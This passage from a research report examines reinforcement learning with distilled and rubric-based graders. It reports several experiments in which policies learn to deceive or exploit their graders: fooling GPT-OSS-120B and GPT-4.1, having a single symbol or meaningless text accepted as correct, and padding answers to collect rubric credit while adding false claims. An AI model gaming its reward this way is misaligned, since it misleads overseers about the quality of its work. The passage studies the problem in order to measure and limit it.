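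|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on agreement | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, trained on the teacher's reasoning, then on agreement | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, trained on the teacher's reasoning, then on agreement | 89.3 | Keep rising |

A grader's agreement with the teacher on fixed responses didn't predict what happened in training. The 14B grader with a rubric agreed with the teacher more often than the 4B reasoning grader did, but the policies trained against it declined, while those trained against the 4B grader did not. Among graders without reasoning, larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues also found, but no size prevented the decline.

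The rubric run is the most relevant to rubric rewards. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14B grader used it both while learning to grade and while training the policies. The rubric raised the grader's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before fine-tuning, but added only two points afterward. The grader gave one overall score, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate verdicts for each rubric item would have held up better.

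Small graders needed to train on the teacher's reasoning. A 4B grader that learned only from agreement scored 85.1, less than a point below one that had also seen the teacher's reasoning, yet the policies trained with it declined. Graders that wrote more reasoning also produced better policies. An 8B grader that wrote about 43 tokens per response had an agreement of 79.9, and its policies declined more severely than those of a grader that wrote 200. The best results came from a grader that wrote about 980.

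The policies trained with the best reasoning graders learned to deceive graders instead of giving better answers. Their scores from the teacher rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which looked like success until the researchers read the responses. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a grader from outside the experiment. One of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

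Reasoning therefore made the small graders better copies of the teacher, but no harder to exploit than the teacher itself. A policy trained with a poor copy learns to exploit mistakes that only the copy makes, which the teacher can detect. With a good copy, training can continue until the policy exploits mistakes that both graders make, which can't be detected from the teacher's score.

Reasoning also uses up much of the saving from a small grader. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning grader, for about 120 hours. The grader used about 3,840 processor-hours, which would cost $9,600 at $2.50 per processor-hour.

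### A distilled grader with a narrower task

In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes step-by-step instructions for goals such as selling a share of an apartment. The distilled grader, How2Judge, compares the instructions with a reference procedure and decides whether they contain a critical failure, a mistake that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. For example, instructions for the apartment sale fail if they leave out the 30-day wait in which the co-owners can buy the share. How2Judge gives one verdict per response and doesn't use weighted criteria.

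GPT-5 supplied about 73,000 labels for training a Qwen3-8B grader. The researchers ran GPT-5 twice on each example and kept only those that got the same verdict both times. This removes accidental errors, but it also removes borderline cases, so the distilled grader was trained on fewer of them.

How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of 200 procedures and with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 83.0%, which is five more procedures than How2Judge.

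Chang and colleagues then used How2Judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for 1,000 steps. The share of procedures that How2Judge judged free of critical failures rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, from 38.5% to 48.6% for Qwen3-8B. The gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the same responses, so the policies had not just learned How2Judge's mistakes. Gemini is the more independent check, because How2Judge was trained to imitate GPT-5 and the two may share some mistakes.

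Several features of this experiment probably helped. How2Judge had a reference procedure to compare with each response. Its training examples came from 14 models, while the science probe's came from two sources. The policy also earned separate rewards for following the format and for staying close to the reference's length. Without the length reward, responses grew to 1.34 to 1.53 times the reference's length, with large apparent gains that the team attributes to length. The distilled grader could therefore be exploited in at least one way, though a reward based on a simple word count was enough to prevent it.

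### More accurate in tests, worse in training

Fine-tuning can make a grader both more accurate and easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies on mathematics problems with known answers. A program compared each answer with the known one. Programs often reject correct answers written in an unusual form, so when the program found no match, a small model checked whether the two were equivalent.

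The small model was a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1. The team fine-tuned a copy to check answers, then tested the copy and the original on answers that the program had rejected. Fine-tuning raised precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, from 0.68 to 0.73. It also raised recall, the share of correct answers that the model accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62.

It trained a worse policy. These are the average scores of the best checkpoints on six mathematics benchmarks:

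| Training grader | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Program alone | 55.0 |
| Program and original 1.5B model | 57.3 |
| Program and fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 |

To see what went wrong, the team had GPT-4o grade 1,000 responses at each checkpoint. For about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned grader stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then it rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the fine-tuned grader accepted as a correct answer.

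The original model was also vulnerable to such tricks when tested directly. It accepted 21.7% of wrong answers that began with a sentence claiming the answer was correct, and the fine-tuned version accepted 35.0%. The policy trained with the original model never learned to exploit this weakness, possibly because the policy was not capable enough. A good training run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to use with a stronger policy.

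Graders that gave a verdict without reasoning were much harder to fool. xVerify-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, accepted 0.2% of the wrong answers that claimed to be correct, and a 0.5B version accepted none. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3B version, the grader's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

This seems to contradict the results of Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose graders did worse without reasoning, but the tasks are very different. Comparing a short answer with a known one requires little reasoning, and a misleading response can cause the grader to reason incorrectly. To rate an open-ended response without a reference, the grader must work out what a good response would contain. Most rubric criteria are somewhere in between, so neither result shows whether a distilled rubric grader should reason.

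### Why distilled graders age

A distilled grader learns from a fixed set of responses, but the policy's responses become less like that set as training continues. Any fixed grader can become less accurate as responses change. A distilled grader has the further problem that nobody has checked whether it still imitates its teacher on responses unlike those it was trained on.

The probe's formula shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that training changes the policy's style, and the activations shift from $h$ to $h + \delta$. The input to $\sigma$ then changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The teacher's labels determine $w$ well only in directions in which the labelled responses differed. If the responses hardly varied in the direction of $\delta$, the value of $w \cdot \delta$ is largely an accident of fitting. Some of these accidents raise the reward, and reinforcement learning favours changes that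 raise the reward, so the policy tends towards unfamiliar responses that the probe overrates.

Graders can also become less accurate as the models they grade improve. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based programs for checking mathematics answers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and gave answers in forms that the rules didn't cover. A distilled grader trained mostly on weak responses might similarly underrate good ones, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

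One remedy is to have the teacher label some of the policy's latest responses and then retrain the distilled grader on them. At the price Xie and colleagues paid, labelling 500 responses every 100 steps would cost about $19 over an 800-step run. Changing the grader between steps shouldn't disrupt GRPO much, because GRPO compares rewards only within a group. However, the grader stayed the same throughout every training run described in this section, so the benefit of retraining it is unknown.

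Xie and colleagues also suggest that a trained probe can grade later runs in the same setting without new labels. However, its accuracy was about 65% on responses from unfamiliar models, so it is worth checking the probe on the new policy's responses first. A few hundred labels would be enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy.

Retraining a small grader on new labels from its teacher corrects only the mistakes that the teacher doesn't also make. In the runs with reasoning graders, GPT-OSS-120B would have labelled the deceptive responses as excellent, and a grader retrained on those labels would have learned to reward them more reliably. The responses also fooled GPT-4.1, so checking with a second grader might not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by reading the responses.

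## Whether the grader's own ability limits the policy

A policy that learns only from a grader's verdicts may never improve beyond what the grader can recognise. The argument for this recognition limit is that a reward teaches the policy something useful only where the grader's verdicts are right, and the grader is reliably right only about qualities it can recognise. Training also reinforces every kind of response the grader credits, including those it credits by mistake. Once the policy has learned everything the grader can recognise, further training can therefore only teach it to exploit the grader.

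A stronger claim, the task limit, is that a policy can't outperform its grader at the task itself. If that were true, a model that writes poor medical advice could never train another model to write good advice. The task limit follows from the recognition limit only if recognising good advice is as hard as writing it.

### When a grader relies on its own answers

The two limits coincide when the grader marks each response by comparing it with its own answer. Suppose a grader answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Policy A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and policy B gets the same 80 plus 10 more. The grader disagrees with A on 5 questions and with B on 10, so it gives the better policy the lower score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal happens whenever all the models correctly answer every question the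 grader gets right. A policy that copied all the grader's answers, including the mistakes, would get the highest reward but answer only 80 questions correctly.

A rubric avoids this trap if it tells the grader what to look for. The grader will still make mistakes, but they don't necessarily hold the policy down to the grader's own accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of responses that meet a criterion, $t$ the chance that the grader credits a response that meets it, and $f$ the chance that it credits one that doesn't. The average verdict is

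$$E[g] = f + (t-f)\,p$$

If the grader passes $t = 0.8$ of the responses that meet a criterion and $f = 0.4$ of those that don't, and $p = 0.3$ of responses meet it, the grader is right 66% of the time and the average reward is 0.52. If every response met the criterion, the average reward would be 0.8. Training could therefore in principle bring the policy to meet the criterion 100% of the time, even with a grader that starts out wrong about a third of the time. The grader's errors add noise and slow training, but they don't change its direction.

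This assumes that the policy can't influence the grader's mistakes. If the grader always gives a reward of 1 to some style of response that fails the criterion, training will favour that style over responses that meet the criterion, which get 0.8 on average. The recognition limit therefore depends on which mistakes the policy can learn to trigger.

### A frozen copy of the policy as the grader

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues contains a counterexample to the task limit. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with a copy of itself as the grader, its HealthBench score rose from 23.4 to 45.3, almost twice what the grader itself would have scored.

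Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tried self-grading on a harder task and had human experts judge the result. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives a research goal and writes a plan for achieving it. One goal is to design a system that improves the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. Llama-4-Maverick extracted the goals from published papers, along with a rubric and a reference plan for each goal. Claude-4-Sonnet then selected the best examples and cut each rubric to ten criteria.

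The grader is a frozen copy of the untrained policy. It receives the criteria and the reference plan, while the policy receives only the goal. For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the policy's plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, overlooking no flaws and avoiding unnecessary cost, and lists any violations. It credits the criterion only if it finds none. Goel and colleagues found that graders of this size were too lenient, so they prompted the grader to list the plan's weaknesses before judging the criteria. They also penalised plans longer than 750 words.

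Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. These are the shares of comparisons in which they preferred the trained model's plan:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
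| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The grader was the untrained model, so a policy can become better than its grader at the grader's own task, at least as judged by these experts.

Three frontier models, GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet, also scored plans in machine learning, medicine and other quantitative sciences. The trained models improved in every field, with relative gains of 12–22% according to the paper's abstract but 10–15% according to its results section. This evidence is weaker than the experts' preference because the frontier models' majority verdict had a kappa of only about 0.30 with the experts' consensus, and because Claude-4-Sonnet had also selected the training data and guided the team's choices during development.

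The same experiment supports the recognition limit. The grader's own scores rose throughout training, but Claude-4-Sonnet's scores stopped keeping up after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling the grader. They used the checkpoint from step 100.

The limit is clearest on cost. The grader rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude-4-Sonnet rated them as less and less so. The experts agreed with Claude, usually finding the trained model's plans less feasible. The grader could apparently judge soundness, on which the policy improved, but not cost.

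### How much the rubric contributes

The grader in this experiment used a rubric based on a paper that the policy never saw. To measure how much this helped, Goel and colleagues trained a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with the 30B model as the grader and Claude-4-Sonnet as the evaluator. The untrained policy satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training raised this to 29.7% with the full rubric, but only to 20.9% when the grader had just the general guidelines. About half of the gain therefore depended on criteria specific to each goal. The general guidelines alone produced the other half, which suggests that a grader can also teach general good practice without specific outside knowledge.

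The trained 4B policy also scored higher than the reference plans, which satisfied 24.1% of the criteria. The reference material given to the grader therefore does not limit the policy either, though these references were easy to beat because Llama-4-Maverick often left out important details.

A stronger grader made less difference than the rubric did. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the 4B policy reached 21.7% when it graded itself and 23.3% with the 30B grader. This small gain may come from longer training, since the self-graded run lasted 100 steps and the 30B-graded run lasted 200.

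A model also writes much better responses when it can see the rubric. The table shows the frontier panel's scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, before training and at the best checkpoint after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

| Subject | Untrained, no rubric | Untrained, with rubric | Best trained checkpoint, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
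| Science | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Training closed about a quarter of the gap in medicine and a sixth in science. The model could already write responses that met most of the criteria, so its writing ability does not explain the low trained scores. A weak grader explains only a small part of the shortfall, since the medical policy finished at only 0.43 with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, even on a slightly more lenient version of the measure.

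The main thing the policy lacked was the list of things to include. A better policy could supply some of that list from its own medical knowledge, but some items reflect the rubric writer's choices. No policy could guess every item on a list of 26, so part of the gap would probably remain even with a perfect grader.

The high scores are also weak evidence of the model's own knowledge. One medical criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A model given this criterion can copy the fact into its response without any knowledge of obstetrics, and the grader only has to find it there, as with the criterion about freezing water. Criteria that require a specific assertion carry 49.4% of the weight in a sample of the medical rubrics. For these criteria, checking a response is much easier than writing one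 without the rubric, so the task limit fails.

### Larger policies with the same grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader each time. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the frontier panel, which suggests that the grader's ability alone did not fix the level a policy could reach. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy and step 200 for the 14B policy. For the 32B policy, it was highest at step 400, the last checkpoint.

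This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but it doesn't show that the larger policies learned more from GPT-4o-mini's grading. A larger model is likely to start from a higher score. GPT-4o-mini gave all three policies similar rewards by the end, although the panel's scores differed. Its rewards therefore largely failed to reflect the extra quality of the larger policies, which probably came from their pretraining rather than from its grading. The larger policies also exploited GPT-4o-mini about as much as the 7B one did.

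A grader can also be smaller than its policy. Xie and colleagues used a 1.7B probe to train a 4B policy. But GPT-4o supplied the probe's labels, so the result is better evidence about the grader's size than about the knowledge behind its verdicts.

### Criteria that require knowledge

Checking an answer can be as hard as writing one. A grader can apply a criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" only if it can identify incorrect statements.

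*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' judgments of whether answers were correct with those of experts. Without a correct reference answer, the models agreed well with the experts only on questions the models could answer themselves. Giving them a reference written by an expert largely fixed the problem. A grader's ability to answer the question therefore still limits it when it has to judge correctness without a reference.

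A reference answer is less useful for long responses, because the grader can use it to check only the claims it covers. In the medical experiment that compared self-distillation with GRPO, Rezaei and colleagues counted about 16 medical claims per response before training and 38 after GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Based on the shares that GPT-5.4 judged false, false claims rose from about 5 to about 17 per response. A reference of ordinary length would not mention most of these, so a grader would need to know medicine or search for evidence to catch them.

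The effect of a grader's mistake also depends on which response it misjudges. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that policies exploit a reward mainly because it fails to separate excellent responses from very good ones. Errors among the best responses matter most because training concentrates on those responses.

Suppose that instead of training the policy, someone generates 16 responses and keeps the one the grader ranks highest. If the grader orders the better half of possible responses correctly and the worse half at random, the random ordering affects the choice only when all 16 responses come from the worse half. The chance of that is 1 in 65,536.

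Now suppose that the grader ranks all responses correctly, except that it gives the best tenth the same top score. When it picks from 16 samples, its choice is better than 93% of all responses on average, compared with 94% for a perfect grader. With 1,000 samples, the figures are 95% and 99.9%. The grader's inability to distinguish the best responses therefore matters more when selection is stronger.

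This is another reason to distrust accuracy tests on an untrained policy's responses. Most of those responses are mediocre, so the test barely measures how well the grader separates very good ones. *Chasing the Tail* addresses this by comparing strong responses with one another to write criteria that describe what makes the best ones better. This again puts the knowledge into the rubric, where even a modestly capable grader can use it.

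### Measuring a policy that has overtaken its grader

Even if a policy can become better than its grader, the grader may not be able to measure the improvement. Dorner and colleagues calculate how much a grader's verdicts can help estimate a model's true score. They assume that each response is either right or wrong, and that the researcher has a limited number of expensive true labels but unlimited verdicts from the grader. Because the verdicts may be biased, the researcher uses the true labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

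If $\rho$ is the correlation between the true labels and the verdicts, the verdicts are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The main theorem covers a grader that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2, so even unlimited verdicts from the grader can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

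For example, suppose that a model is right 90% of the time and the grader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the most favourable case, the grader catches all 10 of the model's failures in 100 responses and wrongly reports 10 correct responses as failures, so half of the failures it reports are mistakes. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so 1,000 true labels combined with any number of verdicts are at most as useful as 1,800 true labels alone.

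The proof assumes the researcher draws the labelled responses at random and uses an estimate that is right on average. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version for graders that give probabilities, with one standard estimation method. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons with yes-or-no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong models graded a much weaker one. The limit rises as the grader improves, so if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can be as high as 4.

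The theorem concerns evaluation and doesn't bound training. Estimating a score requires knowing how large the grader's bias is, whereas training only requires better responses to earn higher rewards on average. In the example above, the grader credits eight-ninths of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It understates the model's score, but it could still work well for training because its average reward rises whenever the model gets more answers right.

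The theorem's main assumption also fails for most current rubric training. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the frontier panel on 92% of medical verdicts, while the trained policies met fewer than half of the criteria. Because the grader was right about a criterion far more often than the policy met it, the grader's verdicts could save more than half of the labels. The limit would apply only if a policy met more than about 92% of the criteria.

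The theorem is more relevant at the frontier, where no stronger model is available as the evaluator. Goel and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet for checks such as deciding when to stop training, and they point out that applying their method to a frontier model would require human experts for those checks. Their one expert study took 225 hours, and experts often disagree, so even the true labels in the theorem can be hard to obtain.

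### What a perfect grader would still reward

Even a grader that made no mistakes would reward a response only for meeting the rubric's criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in their medical run with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. They had the frontier panel compare the untrained model's responses to 500 prompts with the final checkpoint's, both with and without the rubric.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities without seeing the rubric:

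| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes are unlikely to explain this, because the frontier panel also preferred the trained model when the panel applied the rubric. The trained model was better at satisfying the rubric but, in the panel's opinion, worse at answering the question.

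The instructions for the comparison without the rubric probably exaggerate the decline. Under them, the panel had to rank a short, accurate response above a longer one that lists many items and gets several wrong. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, not their share, so a response with three times as many claims gets a lower rating even if the same fraction of them are false. No physicians compared the responses, and patients might value completeness more than the panel did. But all three panel members gave the trained model a lower overall rating, so the result doesn't depend on a single model's ratings.

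The weights in the rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward the response for containing something carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be free of errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%. The table shows how well the policy satisfied each kind of criterion before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

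| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
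| Makes no false claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add because the same sentence about consulting a doctor suits many prompts. It got worse only on criteria about leaving something out.

With weights like these, adding a sentence usually raises the policy's expected reward. The sentence may earn credit for a listed fact, and the rubric will probably not penalise it if it's irrelevant or false. Similarly, under the bicarbonate rubric from the start of this report, a response could meet all seven requirements, add three false statements about drug interactions and still earn a reward of 1 from a perfect grader.

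Even a criterion that forbids false claims gives little protection, because it is graded only pass or fail. A response with one false claim fails, and ten more false claims don't increase the penalty. The untrained policy already failed most criteria of this kind, so on many prompts it could add more claims without any further penalty under these criteria. A criterion that deducted something for each false claim would penalise each addition, but it would need a grader that could recognise every false claim.

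As responses to a prompt met more of the criteria for what to include, they tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to meeting these criteria. These correlations fit the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by training a policy on rubrics with different weights.

A stronger grader still reduced the loss in quality. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell 2.26 points below the untrained model's after training with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 points below it after training with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

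The results were also milder on HealthBench, where the overall rating of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B fell by only 0.24. Its responses to HealthBench prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times. The HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, have 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content, but this better balance can't have improved the policy's behaviour because the policy never trained on them.

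In the research-plan experiment, by contrast, human experts preferred the trained model without relying on the rubric. The 750-word limit kept the policy from using the easiest way to gain credit, which was to write more, and the grader had to look for flaws in every part of a plan that it credited. Either measure could explain why that policy improved overall while the medical one declined, but the tasks and evaluators also differed. Testing the explanation would require retraining the medical policy with the same grader and a length limit.
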